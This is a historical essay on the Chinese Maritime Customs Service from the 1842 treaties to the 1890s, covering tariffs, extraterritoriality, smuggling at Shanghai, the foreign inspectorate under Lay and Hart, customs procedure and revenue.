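# The Chinese Maritime Customs Service: foreign control of a state's revenue without ruling it

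## The treaty tariff, extraterritoriality and the foreign inspectors at Shanghai, 1842–1854

The Chinese Maritime Customs Service was the Chinese government office that assessed the duties merchants owed on China's foreign trade. Foreigners ran it from 1854 to 1950, and Britons dominated the foreign staff. China remained an independent state throughout, under the Qing dynasty and from 1912 as a republic, and the Service's foreign head, the Inspector General, owed his post to the Chinese government. In *The Chinese Maritime Customs Service, 1854–1949*, the historian Richard Horowitz writes that the Service also looked after harbours and lighthouses, handled the payment of foreign loans, published a long run of reports and gave Chinese officials technical help.

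Historians use the term "informal empire" for power over another country's affairs without annexing or governing it. They often discuss the Customs Service under this term, but it fits awkwardly because the Service's foreign officers were paid by the Chinese government and answered to it.

Part of the awkwardness comes from the word "control", which covers five separate powers: setting the tariff (the list of duties), assessing what each cargo owes, holding the money once the merchant has paid, deciding what the money is for, and appointing the head of the office. Different people can hold these powers. A foreigner who assesses a cargo and then sends the merchant to pay at a Chinese bank can prevent a good deal of fraud without handling the silver. If he also holds the silver, he can refuse to release it. It is therefore useful to ask who held each power in each period, starting with the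 time when the Qing state held all five.

### Duties at Canton before the Opium War

From 1757 the Qing government confined Western merchants to one port, Canton (now Guangzhou). Keller and Shiue (2020) describe this system in *China's Foreign Trade and Investment, 1800-1950*. A guild of Chinese merchants, the Co-hong, had the sole right to deal with the Westerners and answered to the government for the Westerners' dues and their crews' conduct. The superintendent of maritime customs, whom foreigners called the Hoppo, collected duties through the guild's merchants and sent the revenue directly to the imperial household. Foreign traders lived in special quarters outside the city and had to leave for Macau when the four-month season ended.

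A foreign merchant under this system never saw a bill for duty. He sold his whole cargo to one Hong merchant, at a price the Hong merchant set, and bought his tea and silk from the same man, who paid the officials out of what he made on both. When Sir Henry Pottinger, the British negotiator after the war, asked the traders for the existing rates so that he could draw up a tariff, they could not give him an exact rate for any commodity.

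Nobody at Canton had much reason to publish the rates. The Hoppo received little or no salary. He owed the capital a fixed quota of just under 900,000 taels a year (a tael, the unit officials used in their accounts, was about an ounce and a third of silver) and usually sent between 10,000 and 40,000 more. He kept whatever else he collected and used it to pay his staff, to send regular gifts to the court and the high officials of the province, and to make his fortune. People said that a Hoppo spent his first year's receipts on buying the post, his second year's on keeping it, and his third year's on buying his way back into private life. European governments raised revenue in much the same way until the French Revolution.

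The unreported part can only be estimated. At the rates that merchants eventually reported to Pottinger, the British and American cargoes of 1837 would have paid about 6.5 million taels. Allowances for other flags, for opium and for Chinese shipping bring the total to roughly ten million. The merchants had a grievance and were partly guessing, so the total is uncertain, but it would have to be ten times too high to match the quota. All five powers, then, were in Chinese hands, and the reported revenue was a small fraction of what merchants paid.

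### What the treaties of 1842–1844 took away

Britain went to war with China in 1839, after the Qing commissioner Lin Zexu destroyed a large cargo of opium belonging to British traders. Under the Treaty of Nanjing (1842), which ended the war, China ceded Hong Kong, paid an indemnity, abolished the Co-hong's monopoly and opened Xiamen, Fuzhou, Ningbo and Shanghai to foreign trade alongside Canton. Cities opened by treaty to foreign residence and trade were called treaty ports. The United States and France signed their own treaties with China in 1844, at Wanghia and Whampoa.

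A published tariff, the treaty tariff, came with the ports. A copy of the British version survives in the Colonial Office's *CO129-008*, a volume of Hong Kong papers from 1844. It sets a fixed sum of silver per unit of length or weight for each listed good, and a rate of 5 percent of value for anything unlisted. Keller and Shiue put the level on all goods at 5 percent or less. Because most duties were fixed sums of silver, the real rate fell whenever prices rose.

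China could not raise the rate again on its own. Article II of the American treaty (*Treaty of Wang-Hea*, "The World and Japan" Database) allowed changes to the tariff only in consultation with American consuls or other authorised officials, "and with consent thereof". China had lost the right to set its own customs duties, which diplomats later called tariff autonomy.

The same article contained a most-favoured-nation clause. If China granted any further advantage to another nation, Americans were to have "complete, equal, and impartial participation" in it, and they were never to pay higher duties than anyone else. The other powers came to hold similar clauses, so a concession to one spread to the rest without further bargaining, and one power's refusal could block a tariff increase for all. If Britain and France accepted a higher duty on cotton cloth but the United States refused, American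 merchants would go on paying the old duty, and British and French merchants could then claim it too, as an advantage China allowed to Americans.

The treaties also gave foreigners extraterritoriality, the right to be tried by their own consuls under their own law instead of in Chinese courts. An American accused of a crime in China was tried by his consul or another American official under American law (Article XXI). American authorities also judged disputes between Americans (Article XXV) and had jurisdiction over American merchant ships in Chinese harbours (Article XXVI). In customs cases, a Chinese officer could refuse a ship a permit, and the Chinese government could confiscate goods landed without one, but no Chinese magistrate could try the foreigner who had smuggled them.

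Almost everything else about the collection of duties stayed under Chinese control. Under the American treaty the superintendent of customs, the Chinese official responsible for the revenue at each port, could put guards on board ships (Article IX) and appointed the officers who examined cargoes (Article XI). The consul became involved only if the merchant and the officers disagreed about the value of goods, and he had to settle the matter together with the superintendent. Merchants paid their duties to shroffs, Chinese bankers authorised by their government to test and receive silver (Article XIII).

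The consul had one strong means of making ships pay their duties. A ship's master had to lodge the ship's papers with him within 48 hours of anchoring, and the consul returned them only when the superintendent had certified that all duties were paid. Without its papers a ship could not properly leave. The British treaty also made the consuls responsible for seeing that British subjects paid what they owed. Chinese revenue at the new ports therefore depended on foreign consuls being willing to hold up their own countrymen's ships.

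### Smuggling at Shanghai

Few were willing for long. The customs staff at the treaty ports still lived on gratuities, as the Hoppo's men had, and a merchant who was already paying an officer to hurry his cargo along could easily pay him a little more to miscount it. Shippers packed two bales of raw silk as one. They also declared goods under categories with lower duties. In the first months of 1852, importers at Shanghai declared fewer than a thousand pieces of chintz, which carried a fixed duty, and sold 25,000.

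Rutherford Alcock, the British consul, was the one official who tried hard to stop the smuggling. In June 1850 the steamer *Lady Mary Wood* left Shanghai, supposedly empty, and took on 699 bales of silk downriver at Wusong for a senior partner of Jardine, Matheson & Co., one of the dominant trading houses. Alcock made the partner pay the $8,107 in duty he had evaded and fined him $200. The firm protested that it was unfair to punish a practice so common among traders of other nations. On appeal, the Supreme Court at Hong Kong agreed that Alcock had jurisdiction but overturned his judgment, ruling that he should have heard so large a case with assessors.

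The firm had a point about the other nations. Apart from the British and the French, the consuls at the ports were merchants. Sir George Bonham, who was in charge of British relations with China, told London in 1850 that most of the American consuls would much rather ignore smuggling than act against it. An honest British trader under a strict consul was losing money to competitors whose consuls were lax. The British government gave up trying to have its consuls protect the revenue alone, and in July 1851 Bonham informed the Chinese high commissioner of the decision. Chinese officers would have to protect the revenue themselves, although they could not put the foreign merchants on trial.

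### The Small Swords and the promissory notes

The Taiping rebels, who by then dominated much of southern and central China, reached Nanjing in March 1853, and trade at Shanghai stalled. Bankers stopped lending, people hoarded silver, and merchants could not find the cash to pay even a 5 percent duty. Alcock let British ships clear customs against deposits of title deeds and warehouse warrants. No other consul followed him, and he dropped the scheme after a month.

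On 7 September 1853 the Small Swords, a group with ties to the secret societies known as triads, seized the walled city of Shanghai. (Horowitz dates the seizure to 1854, but the consuls were already dealing with its consequences in September 1853.) The next day, looters wrecked the custom house, which stood outside the walls on the riverfront of the foreign settlement. Wu Jianzhang, the superintendent of customs, fled to the settlement. He held that post as Shanghai's Taotai, or circuit intendant, a magistrate over several prefectures.

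The consuls had declared the settlement neutral between the government and the rebels, so they would not let Wu exercise authority there while the rebels held the city. The customs staff had lost their building to looters, and the consuls kept them from opening another, arguing that it would need armed guards and that Qing guards would end the neutrality.

Alcock and his American colleague then devised a stopgap. From 9 September they cleared ships without payment if the merchant signed a promissory note to pay the duty later. On paper this covered nearly the whole port, since British ships carried about 60 percent of the $23.9 million of goods that Shanghai exported in 1853, and American ships about 35 percent. The French consul, however, wrote in October that, with the custom house destroyed, he considered himself free to let French ships come and go without paying anything.

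Both governments disowned the scheme, since a consul had no authority to collect another state's taxes. The American notes stopped on 28 October 1853. On 30 January 1854 Alcock told Wu that the British notes would end too, and that British merchants would then pay only if the merchants of every nation had to pay alike. The British notes covered duties up to 9 February.

Wu kept trying to collect duties. He put his staff in two guard boats moored off the Pudong shore, then in February moved them to the north bank of Suzhou Creek, outside the settlement. But he could not force anyone to pay. In January the American consul had cleared two ships, the *Oneida* and the *Science*, free of duty because ships under other flags were leaving without paying. British merchants responded with their own list of cases: an Austrian ship that had sailed without reporting to any consulate, a Prussian one whose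 consul was an English merchant, Siamese ships, and cargoes of tea and silk loading openly downriver at Wusong. They concluded that British trade should be exempt too. Because the treaties had made equal treatment a right, the lowest duty any trader paid became in practice the rate for everyone, and some traders were paying nothing.

In May Wu moved his collectors inland and set up two stations on the main routes out of Shanghai, where the consuls' neutrality did not apply. The three consuls protested that this broke the treaties, which provided for duties to be paid at the port. For the next two months nobody collected any duty on foreign trade at Shanghai.

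Meanwhile, British merchants disputed the old notes, arguing in July 1854 that Alcock had no power to demand them, that traders under other flags had never signed any, and that China had failed to provide the protection the duties were supposed to pay for. Counsel in London advised that the notes were unenforceable, and in September the British consulate offered to return them. The American merchants, whose notes came to 354,149 taels, had agreed with the Chinese authorities to let the American commissioner, Robert McLane, arbitrate. In November he awarded the Chinese a third of that sum, 118,050 taels, which they received in April 1856. China received nothing for five months of British trade, which was the larger share of the port's business.

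### The agreement of 29 June 1854

Alcock had long thought the main problem was the Chinese custom house. In 1851 he had written that the treaties needed an honest and efficient one, and that China could not supply it. By the spring of 1854 he had a bargain to offer, in which the consuls would relax their neutrality and let a custom house operate inside the settlement, and Wu would employ foreigners in it.

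In a letter to Bonham on 1 May, Alcock wrote of bringing the executive of the custom house under the "effective control of the three treaty powers". In another on 15 June he proposed a foreign inspector whom the consuls and Wu would appoint jointly and who would be the delegate of those powers. The text that Wu and the three consuls agreed on 29 June provided for less foreign control. Its first rule gave the chief difficulty as the impossibility of finding customs officials with enough honesty, vigilance and knowledge of foreign languages. The remedy was "the introduction of a foreign element into the custom-house establishment", and the Taotai would select and appoint the foreigners. They were to provide him with trustworthy instruments for his own work, and the rule did not make them delegates of anybody.

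That rule was only half right about why collection had failed. Customs officers at Shanghai did take bribes, but from foreign merchants. For the previous nine months the consuls had also refused to let Wu open an office, so even an honest Chinese superintendent with perfect English could not have collected the duties in March 1854.

Alcock and the American consul, Murphy, first proposed a single inspector, Arthur Smith of the French consulate. The French consul did not want the responsibility of having his man in sole charge, so each of the three consulates nominated an inspector. Wu appointed Smith, the American Lewis Carr and the Briton Thomas Francis Wade to a board that was to act jointly, at $6,000 a year each. Wade, the only one who knew Chinese, did most of the work of organising the office. When he resigned a year later, Horatio Nelson Lay, another Chinese speaker from the British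 consular service, replaced him.

The new custom house opened on 12 July 1854 with a short set of regulations. The customs would treat any cargo moved after sunset as smuggled and confiscate it. The consuls kept their treaty control over ships. The superintendent was to levy penalties in full, without the old compromises and without regard to person or flag. The customs still acted in the name of Wu, the superintendent, who paid the inspectors out of Chinese funds. The agreement did not change custody of the revenue, and merchants continued to pay their duties into the customs bank that the Taotai had set up in October 1852, an arrangement that lasted some sixty years.

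Each party had reasons to sign. Horowitz stresses the diplomats' fear that if the duties lapsed for long, the treaty system itself might break down. They expected the Qing to defeat the rebels and thought of the inspectors as a temporary measure. In the free port, merchants in good standing were losing business to the least scrupulous, and unpaid notes were piling up. By June the local English newspaper was warning that without a settlement trade would stop or move to Fuzhou and Canton. The merchants wanted a duty that applied equally to every ship. A Chinese office with staff from all three treaty powers could apply one, which no single consul could do.

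Wu was a refugee without an office, responsible for revenue he could not collect, and the consuls protecting him were the ones offering to restore it. It is therefore debatable whether he consented. He did keep his title, the money and the right to appoint, which was more than Alcock's drafts had offered him. But in December 1855 an imperial edict banished him to the frontier for his friendly dealings with foreign merchants and for hiding in a foreigner's house while pretending to be away on official business. The edict cleared him of stealing the duties and did not mention the inspectors. Some contemporaries believed his real offence was the exact accounts, which left higher officials less to skim. This is plausible, but nothing in the edict supports it.

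### Who held the five powers in late 1854

| Power | Canton before 1842 | Shanghai, late 1854 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the tariff | The Qing government | The treaties; China could change it only with the treaty powers' consent |
| Assessing the duty | The Hoppo, through the Hong merchants | Three foreign inspectors, under the Chinese superintendent |
| Holding the money | The Hoppo | A Chinese customs bank |
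| Deciding its use | The Hoppo and the imperial household | Qing officials |
| Appointing the head | The imperial court | The court chose the superintendent; he appointed the inspectors whom the consuls nominated |

China lost the first power at every open port in the war. The second, assessing foreign cargoes, passed to foreigners only at Shanghai; Chinese officials kept it at the other four ports until after the trade rules of 8 November 1858 (*Agreement containing rules of trade*, "The World and Japan" Database). For the last row, the text of the agreement and the practice already differed. Wu signed the appointments, but the consulates had supplied the three names, and the agreement did not specify whose orders an inspector should follow if his consul and his Chinese superior disagreed.

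## How the Customs Service worked under Lay and Hart, 1855–1895

For their first four years, the foreign inspectors at Shanghai worked for both the Taotai, who paid them, and the consulates that had picked them. The French and American inspectors stayed on their consulates' staffs and treated the customs as a side duty. Only Horatio Nelson Lay, Wade's successor, worked on it full time. A foreign firm that disliked the inspectors' ruling could appeal to a consul.

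In August 1857 the American trading house Russell & Co. asked to move 1,600 bags of rice from an American ship to a brig under the French flag. China let in foreign rice free of duty but forbade the export of its own, and the inspectors refused such transfers because nobody could tell the two apart. The firm's application described the rice as coming from Calcutta. A representative of the French consul said the same day that it was Siamese, and the next day's application described it as Javanese. The firm then moved the rice without a permit. When customs officers seized 400 bags, it shipped two more boatloads with the French consul's approval and drove off the officers who came to protest. The inspectors wrote to the consul to explain their actions, but he returned the letter unopened, saying he could discuss French interests only with the Chinese authorities or his fellow consuls.

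Some of the old bribery survived. In 1858 a British consular official reported that a man from one of the large, long-established firms had told him, unprompted, that he could still "arrange for" duties through his Chinese staff just as he had before 1854. Even so, Shanghai reported 2.9 million taels in duties in 1859, excluding opium. There were no official returns before 1854, but the consuls estimated that the best year had brought in less than 1.9 million. Trade also grew over this period, so the inspectors were responsible for only part of the increase.

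### From one port to a national office, 1856–1861

Merchants at Shanghai objected less to the duties than to their competitors at other ports not facing the same controls. The other four ports kept their Chinese custom houses, where an exporter could load faster and, with a bribe, more cheaply. In 1856 the American merchants therefore asked their government's representative to abolish the Shanghai office. Most of the British merchants wanted the same office at every port instead, and by 1857 the Shanghai Chamber of Commerce was asking for it. Duties were not reliably collected at the other ports. At Fuzhou in August 1856 the American merchants, angry that nobody had been punished for the murder of an American named Cunningham, sent off four tea ships without paying duty. The British consul then offered to clear British ships against written promises to pay, much as Alcock had done at Shanghai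 three years earlier, before everyone agreed to go back to the custom house.

By then Britain and France were fighting China in the Second Opium War. The treaties of Tianjin (1858) opened more ports, and Rule X of the trade rules of 8 November 1858 provided for one uniform system of levying duty at every port. The Chinese government would appoint a high officer to supervise foreign trade. He could engage any British subject he chose, "independently of the suggestion or nomination of any British authority", to help him collect customs revenue, prevent smuggling and manage harbours, lights and buoys.

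This wording allowed China to hire foreigners but did not require it to. In practice China had less choice, because the uniform system was compulsory, Shanghai had the only model British merchants were asking for, and an allied army was occupying Canton. But the rule also ended the consuls' right to nominate inspectors, which they had used in 1854, and formally the inspectors now served only the Chinese government.

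Lay extended the system south, opening a custom house at Canton in October 1859, with British and French troops still in the city, and another at Shantou in January 1860. In August 1860 the British government barred its subjects from helping China collect revenue while the two countries were fighting. Lay resigned and advised his British colleagues to do the same. At least one of them ignored him, and by 20 September Lay was back at his post.

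The Conventions of Beijing, which ended the war that October, gave both sides reason to want accurate accounts. China owed Britain and France eight million taels each. Apart from some early instalments, it was to pay them from customs duties, with each power receiving one-fifth of the gross receipts every quarter. Accurate accounts would let the creditors check that they were getting their full share and help Beijing make sure it received the remaining three-fifths. Thomas Wade, the former Shanghai inspector, translated the Qing documents on the new arrangements and explained that one phrase in them meant a paper, signed by both parties, to show that the deduction was in proportion to the collection.

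In January 1861 the court created the Zongli Yamen, an office for foreign affairs under Prince Gong, the emperor's half-brother, who had negotiated the peace. On 21 January Gong appointed Lay Inspector General of Customs, a title Lay was already using. The letter of appointment gave him general supervision over the customs revenue and foreign trade. He was to help the officers the government appointed to collect the revenue, and to stop foreigners passing off Chinese merchants' goods as their own. Because Chinese officials could not judge one foreigner against another, Lay was to be responsible for the conduct of the foreign staff, keep them out of trade and dismiss those who were unsuitable. The Inspector General's later power over his staff grew from this clause. Horowitz writes that the Yamen was unsure about the Service at first but soon saw its value. By 1864 the Service had custom houses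 at a dozen ports, from Canton to Niuzhuang in Manchuria.

### The Lay–Osborn flotilla, 1862–1863

A few months after his appointment, Lay was badly wounded while helping defend the Shanghai settlement against marauders, and he went home to England on leave. The Yamen appointed two commissioners, G. H. Fitz-Roy and Robert Hart, in his place, and Hart did the work. Hart, a young Ulsterman, had entered the British consular service in China in 1854 and resigned in 1859 to join the Canton customs.

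In March 1862, while the Taiping rebels still held Nanjing, Prince Gong acted on Hart's suggestion and had him write to Lay with orders to buy a steam fleet in England and send it out without delay. Lay bought seven steamers and a store ship and engaged Captain Sherard Osborn of the Royal Navy to command them. In October Gong confirmed in writing that Lay could make whatever arrangements he judged desirable to buy and man the ships.

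Lay read this very broadly. On 16 January 1863 he and Osborn signed an agreement in London under which Osborn would command every European-built ship in the emperor's employ, and Chinese ships with European crews as well. Osborn would obey orders from the emperor, who was six years old, only if they came through Lay. Lay, who had been in Chinese pay for eight years, undertook not to pass on any order "of the reasonableness of which he is not satisfied". In effect, a customs official would have held a veto over the Chinese navy. Lay later explained that he had seen himself as working for the Chinese government, not under it, and that "the notion of a gentleman acting under an Asiatic barbarian is preposterous".

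Beijing expected a different arrangement. In October 1862 Hart had written to propose that a senior Chinese officer share control with Osborn, that each ship have a Chinese officer, and that the crews include gunners from Hunan, sailors from Shandong and Manchu marines. Lay said the letter never reached him. When Osborn arrived in September 1863, instructions from Prince Gong made him assistant to a Chinese commander-in-chief and put him under the orders of the provincial governors wherever he operated. The two who mattered were Zeng Guofan and Li Hongzhang, whose armies were closing in on Nanjing and Suzhou. They had done more than anyone to keep the dynasty in power, and Prince Gong could hardly have overruled them even if he had wanted to.

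Osborn went to Beijing and demanded that the court ratify his agreement. He argued, with some reason, that unless his orders came through a channel he trusted, he might be given cruel ones and have no protection if he refused them. But Charles Gordon, another British officer, was then leading a force under Li Hongzhang and dealt with the same problem by threatening to resign. After three weeks without an answer he could accept, Osborn announced that he would disband his own force.

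Foreign diplomats worried that the Taiping or a hostile Japanese lord might get hold of the ships. Anson Burlingame, the American minister in Beijing, feared that the Confederate states would buy them to raid American shipping. Frederick Bruce, the British minister, ordered Osborn to send them to Britain or India, to be sold for China's benefit. By the end of October, China had spent 1,295,000 taels on the fleet and owed another 375,000 for sending it home, over £550,000 in all, and had so far received nothing in return.

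Lay had meanwhile spent the summer in Beijing, demanding a palace to live in and the dismissal of two Chinese colleagues whom the court had appointed to share control of the customs. He put off showing his accounts and, according to Horowitz, threatened to take over the collection of the duties, which would have given a foreigner custody of the money. Prince Gong never received him. On 15 November 1863 the Yamen dismissed him, telling the foreign ministers that a Chinese subject would have faced punishment under the law. It nevertheless gave him back pay, expenses and a gratuity worth about £14,000.

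The affair showed that the court could appoint and dismiss the head of the Service, at least in 1863. It does not show how the court would have fared against united foreign opposition, since Bruce condemned Lay's conduct in his reports to London and Burlingame also took the Chinese side. Even with that support, the Chinese government could not take delivery of a fleet it had paid for. A British captain declined to hand it over, and a British diplomat decided where it went.

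### One cargo through the port

The Yamen made Hart Inspector General the same day, and the routine he supervised changed little over the next thirty years. The Shanghai rules printed in *Port, Consular, Customs, Pilotage, and Harbour Regulations, &c* show how it worked for a British ship that brought in cotton cloth and took away tea.

The master lodged his ship's papers with the consul, as the treaties required, and reported his cargo to the customs. Each merchant with goods on board then applied to the custom house to land them, stating the number of packages and their marks, weight and quantity. He also handed in his delivery order, the document that entitled him to the goods, which the customs stamped and returned. The customs could confiscate the goods if the order had no stamp. Goods could come ashore only between sunrise and sunset, at authorised jetties, in cargo boats registered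 with the customs and marked with their numbers in English and Chinese.

Officers examined the goods and compared them with the declaration. They counted or weighed most cargo, since the tariff set a sum of silver per piece or per picul (133⅓ pounds). The customs then wrote out a memorandum of the duty. The merchant took it to the Haikwan ("maritime customs") Bank, a Chinese bank that received the duties for the superintendent, and paid in silver. The bank gave him a receipt in Chinese, which he exchanged at the custom house for a printed one in English.

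The tea went through the same steps on its way out. Once the ship was empty, an officer inspected it, shippers applied to load, and the customs stamped their shipping orders. Before the ship sailed, clerks checked the stamped orders against the import and export cargo lists and made sure that all duties had been paid. The customs issued a clearance only after these checks, and the master could then take it to the consul and recover his papers.

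Ports differed on whether a merchant had to pay duty before he collected his goods. At Shanghai he could move his cloth to the warehouse before paying, because the customs could still hold the ship. At Ningbo, under the local rules in *Port, Consular, Customs, and Harbour Regulations, &c*, the goods stayed at the customs jetty until he brought back a receipt from the bank and obtained an order showing that the duty was paid.

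Each port produced two sets of figures. The commissioner, the foreign head of the custom house, reported the duties he had assessed to the Inspector General, who reported to the Zongli Yamen. The superintendent accounted to Beijing for the silver that the bank had received. If the customs assessed 1,250 taels on a cargo and the superintendent reported 1,000, comparing the two reports would reveal the missing 250. Horowitz credits this separation with reducing the chances for corruption and giving Beijing more control over customs revenue than over its other taxes. The comparison could not detect a false assessment. If an examiner took a bribe to count 50 chests as 40, the duty and the payment would agree, but both would be too low. The court could rely only on the honesty of the foreign staff to prevent this, and it held the Inspector General responsible for their conduct.

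### Who received the silver

Under the customs' own rules at Shanghai and Ningbo, the merchant took a customs memorandum to a Chinese bank and paid the duties there. The commissioner did not handle the money, so he could not deduct anything from it. These rules contradict the frequent statement in histories that Hart's office "collected" the revenue, and the claim by some economists that the Service deducted its costs before passing the money on to the Chinese government.

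Chinese officials paid the Service a fixed annual grant out of the customs receipts. The Yamen set this at about 700,000 taels in the 1860s, 1.1 million from 1876 and 1.7 million from 1888, usually between 7 and 9 percent of the duties. If the Service had deducted its costs from the duties it collected, it could have decided for itself how much to spend. Hart instead had to ask the Yamen for an increase, and he waited more than ten years between the increases of 1876 and 1888.

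Hart decided how to spend the grant once he received it. He also controlled four-tenths of the proceeds from fines and confiscated goods, which he generally used to build custom houses; the Yamen and the port's superintendent took three-tenths each. From 1868 he also had seven-tenths of the tonnage dues, a charge on each ship by size, for lighthouses, buoys and harbour works. These sums were small compared with the import and export duties.

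### The duty on tea, and the transit pass

The tariff attached to the 1858 trade rules set an export duty of 2.5 taels per picul of tea, so a merchant who shipped 500 piculs from Shanghai would pay 1,250 taels. For another 625 taels, half the export duty, he could buy a transit pass, which exempted his shipment from all inland taxes between the place where he bought the tea and the port. The main one was lijin, a tax on goods in transit that the provinces had introduced in the 1850s to pay for fighting the rebels. With the pass, he would owe the Chinese state 1,875 taels in all.

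Imports worked the same way. Plain cotton shirting was taxed at 0.08 tael a piece, so the duty on 1,000 pieces was 80 taels at the port, and a pass to any inland market cost 40 more. The same rules legalized opium at a duty of 30 taels a picul, but no pass covered it. Only Chinese merchants could take it inland, where the provinces could tax it as they liked.

The rules did not say how to tax tea that travelled by sea from one Chinese port to another before going abroad. The Yamen wanted to tax it in the traditional way, at every custom house it passed. In 1861 the Shanghai merchants calculated that they might pay three and a half times the tariff, or 8.75 taels a picul, when they thought the legal limit was 3.75. China could levy the tax only with foreign agreement, and Hart, who was in Beijing that summer, told the ministers that he could not call their method wrong but that the foreign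 envoys would raise many objections. The settlement that September kept the full export duty at the first port and added a half duty at the second, which the customs would refund if the tea left China within three months, a period later extended to a year.

Transit passes caused more quarrels than any other treaty provision. Provincial governments paid their armies and officials out of lijin, and goods carried under a pass were exempt from it. At Hankou in 1862 the British consul called in the navy over a dispute about inland taxes, and Bruce told him that his duty in such cases was to protest and report. Provincial officials at first refused to honour many passes, then gradually gave way, and brokers began lending foreign names, for a fee, to cloth owned by Chinese merchants. Chinese owners of foreign goods could obtain passes in practice from 1874 and formally from 1880.

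Tea hardly ever travelled under a transit pass. Foreign exporters bought it at Hankou and Jiujiang, after Chinese dealers had brought it down from the hills and paid lijin on the way, so the 1,875 taels above was a legal maximum that few tea merchants had any reason to pay. Where traders did use the passes, the treaties moved revenue from the provinces, whose accounts Beijing could barely check, to the ports, where it had two sets of figures. The privilege that foreign merchants had won thus strengthened the central government against its governors. It is less clear whether the Qing ministers saw this as a gain, since in 1861 they were worried about losing traffic from the old Chinese custom houses to the new ones.

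### Traders whom Chinese courts could not try

The Service had only its treaty powers against a foreign smuggler, which covered permits, goods and the ship's clearance. It could not arrest him, nor could it remove smuggled goods from his warehouse on its own authority. When a merchant landed cargo from the *Lord of the Isles* without a permit in 1861, Hart told the port's commissioner to have the superintendent press the consul for a warrant. If the consul issued it, the customs were to auction the goods three days after notifying him. If he refused, the superintendent was to send the whole correspondence to the Zongli Yamen.

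In October 1862 the American barque *Agnes* landed goods at Ningbo after sunset. The owners had paid the duty, but landing at night broke the port's rules, and someone had assaulted the customs officer on board. The commissioner claimed the right to confiscate the goods and fine the master, and he refused to let any more cargo ashore until the master paid and apologised. The foreign ministers ruled that he could confiscate only the goods already on shore, and the Chinese government accepted this. He could not hold up the rest of the cargo to enforce a penalty, and only the consul could impose a fine.

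*Mr. Burlingame to Mr. Seward* (1864) set out the general rules for American consuls, which the British, French and Russian ministers approved. China kept the right to enforce its revenue laws, because no treaty had taken it away. But it had given up jurisdiction over foreigners' persons, so it could not fine them and the consuls had to. Where a regulation fixed the fine, the consul had to impose it in full. A merchant who thought a confiscation unjust could have his consul appeal to the minister in Beijing, but neither merchant nor consul was to take the law into his own hands.

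Merchants had wanted much more than this. In 1861 the Shanghai and Hong Kong chambers of commerce asked for consuls to try every customs case. Lord Elgin, who had negotiated the 1858 treaty for Britain, pointed out that other nations' consuls would then claim the same right, and that the consul most lenient with his own countrymen would set the standard for all. This had already happened in Shanghai in 1854.

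Merchants also challenged the customs in court. In October 1861 Bowman & Co. applied to land 80 bales of shirtings at Shanghai, declaring 25 pieces in each. When officers went to check a boatload of 22 bales, eight had already gone to the firm's warehouse without a permit, and the other 14 held 50 pieces each. The firm called this a clerical error. The customs claimed the 22 bales and released the other 58, and the firm asked the Supreme Court in Hong Kong to order the consul to try the case. Bruce insisted that such disputes belonged to diplomats, and London agreed in substance. In August 1863 the British government decided that Britons in the emperor's service remained British subjects but should not be liable in consular courts for their official acts.

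A compromise followed, at Shanghai in June 1864 and at every port by the end of 1867. When a merchant disputed a confiscation, the superintendent heard the case at the custom house with the consul beside him and the commissioner assisting. Cases that carried a fine went to the consul's court, where the commissioner sat on the bench and conducted the prosecution. The superintendent had a three-tenths interest in the goods and the consul was there to protect the defendant, and they often failed to agree on a verdict. But they did agree on a record of the evidence, so when an appeal reached Beijing, the ministers and the Yamen no longer had to choose between two accounts.

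The treaties allowed China to confiscate a foreign ship caught trading at a port not open to foreigners. In 1862 the British vessel *Pearl* carried salt, a prohibited cargo, from one such port to Fuzhou, and Bruce supported the customs' right to seize the ship and cargo, although his own consul disagreed. But over the next half-century the Chinese government never felt strong enough to impose the full penalty.

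Extraterritoriality also applied to the Service's own foreign staff. Hart hired Johannes von Gumpach to teach at a government college in Beijing, then dismissed him on the Yamen's orders. Gumpach sued Hart in a British court in Shanghai and won damages. In 1873 the Privy Council in London set the judgment aside, finding that the dismissal was the Chinese government's act and that Hart had been acting as its servant when he reported on Gumpach. Around 1880 a British customs officer at Canton named Page fatally shot a smuggler during a night landing. The Chinese authorities regarded the shooting as done in the course of duty, but the British consul arrested Page and tried him for manslaughter. Page was acquitted. Hart then ordered that any employee who killed or wounded someone must resign and surrender to his own consul. He also transferred every Englishman out of the Canton office, including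 the commissioner, and replaced them with men of other nationalities.

### Circular No. 8 and Hart's power over the staff

Hart alone controlled postings. He reported to the Zongli Yamen, and everyone else in the Service reported to him. Horowitz describes his authority over promotion and transfer as essentially unfettered. Hart governed through circulars. According to China Families' *Maritime Customs Service Archive* (2021), these were confidential, open only to senior officials such as commissioners, and binding until a later circular expressly replaced them.

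In Circular No. 8 of 1864, the best known of his circulars, Hart told his officers to keep constantly in mind that the Inspectorate was "a Chinese, and not a foreign Service". They were to avoid offending Chinese people and officials. He expected them to suggest improvements but leave the decision to the Qing official concerned. This was prudent, since Lay had been dismissed the year before.

The men who ran the offices were foreigners, most of them British, though Hart recruited and promoted men from other countries so that no one could call the Service a branch of the British legation. When he needed Americans in 1864, the Secretary of State, William Seward, had the presidents of Union, Harvard and Yale choose one man each. The Service's London office set an examination. New arrivals began Chinese lessons at once and had to make progress if they wanted to stay. Hart nevertheless promoted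 his brother James and his brother-in-law Robert Bredon fast enough to annoy their colleagues, and he brought no Chinese into the managerial staff. In the 1860s few Chinese knew the languages the work required, but by the end of his career Qing officials blamed him for not having trained any.

Hart moved his headquarters to Beijing in 1865 because the Yamen wanted him close at hand. Bruce and Burlingame had advised against letting any Inspector General live there, in case people blamed him for advice on matters outside his office. Hart's officers went with Chinese missions to Cuba and Peru to investigate the treatment of Chinese labourers, and they organised China's exhibits at world fairs. In 1885 Hart negotiated with the French premier, Jules Ferry, through the head of his London office to end a war over Vietnam. His letter of appointment covered none of this work, which continued only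 as long as the Yamen kept asking for it.

### The revenue and what the court did with it

The Service assessed about 8.3 million taels in duties in 1865, 12 million in 1875, 14.5 million in 1885 and 22.5 million in 1894. China could not raise the treaty rates on its own, so most of the growth had to come from more trade. The largest jump came from opium in 1887. Britain had agreed in principle in 1876 that the customs should collect the provinces' lijin on imported opium at the port, along with the duty, but it did not settle the terms until 1885. When the change took effect in 1887, the charge on a picul rose from 30 taels to 110, and the year's revenue rose by about five million taels.

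The revenue known to Beijing in the early 1890s was about 89 million taels, according to a British consular estimate, and the maritime customs supplied roughly a quarter of it. Only the land tax brought in more. Officials all over the empire also collected sums that they never reported, so the customs' share of what people actually paid was much smaller. For the court, customs revenue had the further advantage of arriving in silver, at known places, and in amounts recorded by someone outside the collecting hierarchy.

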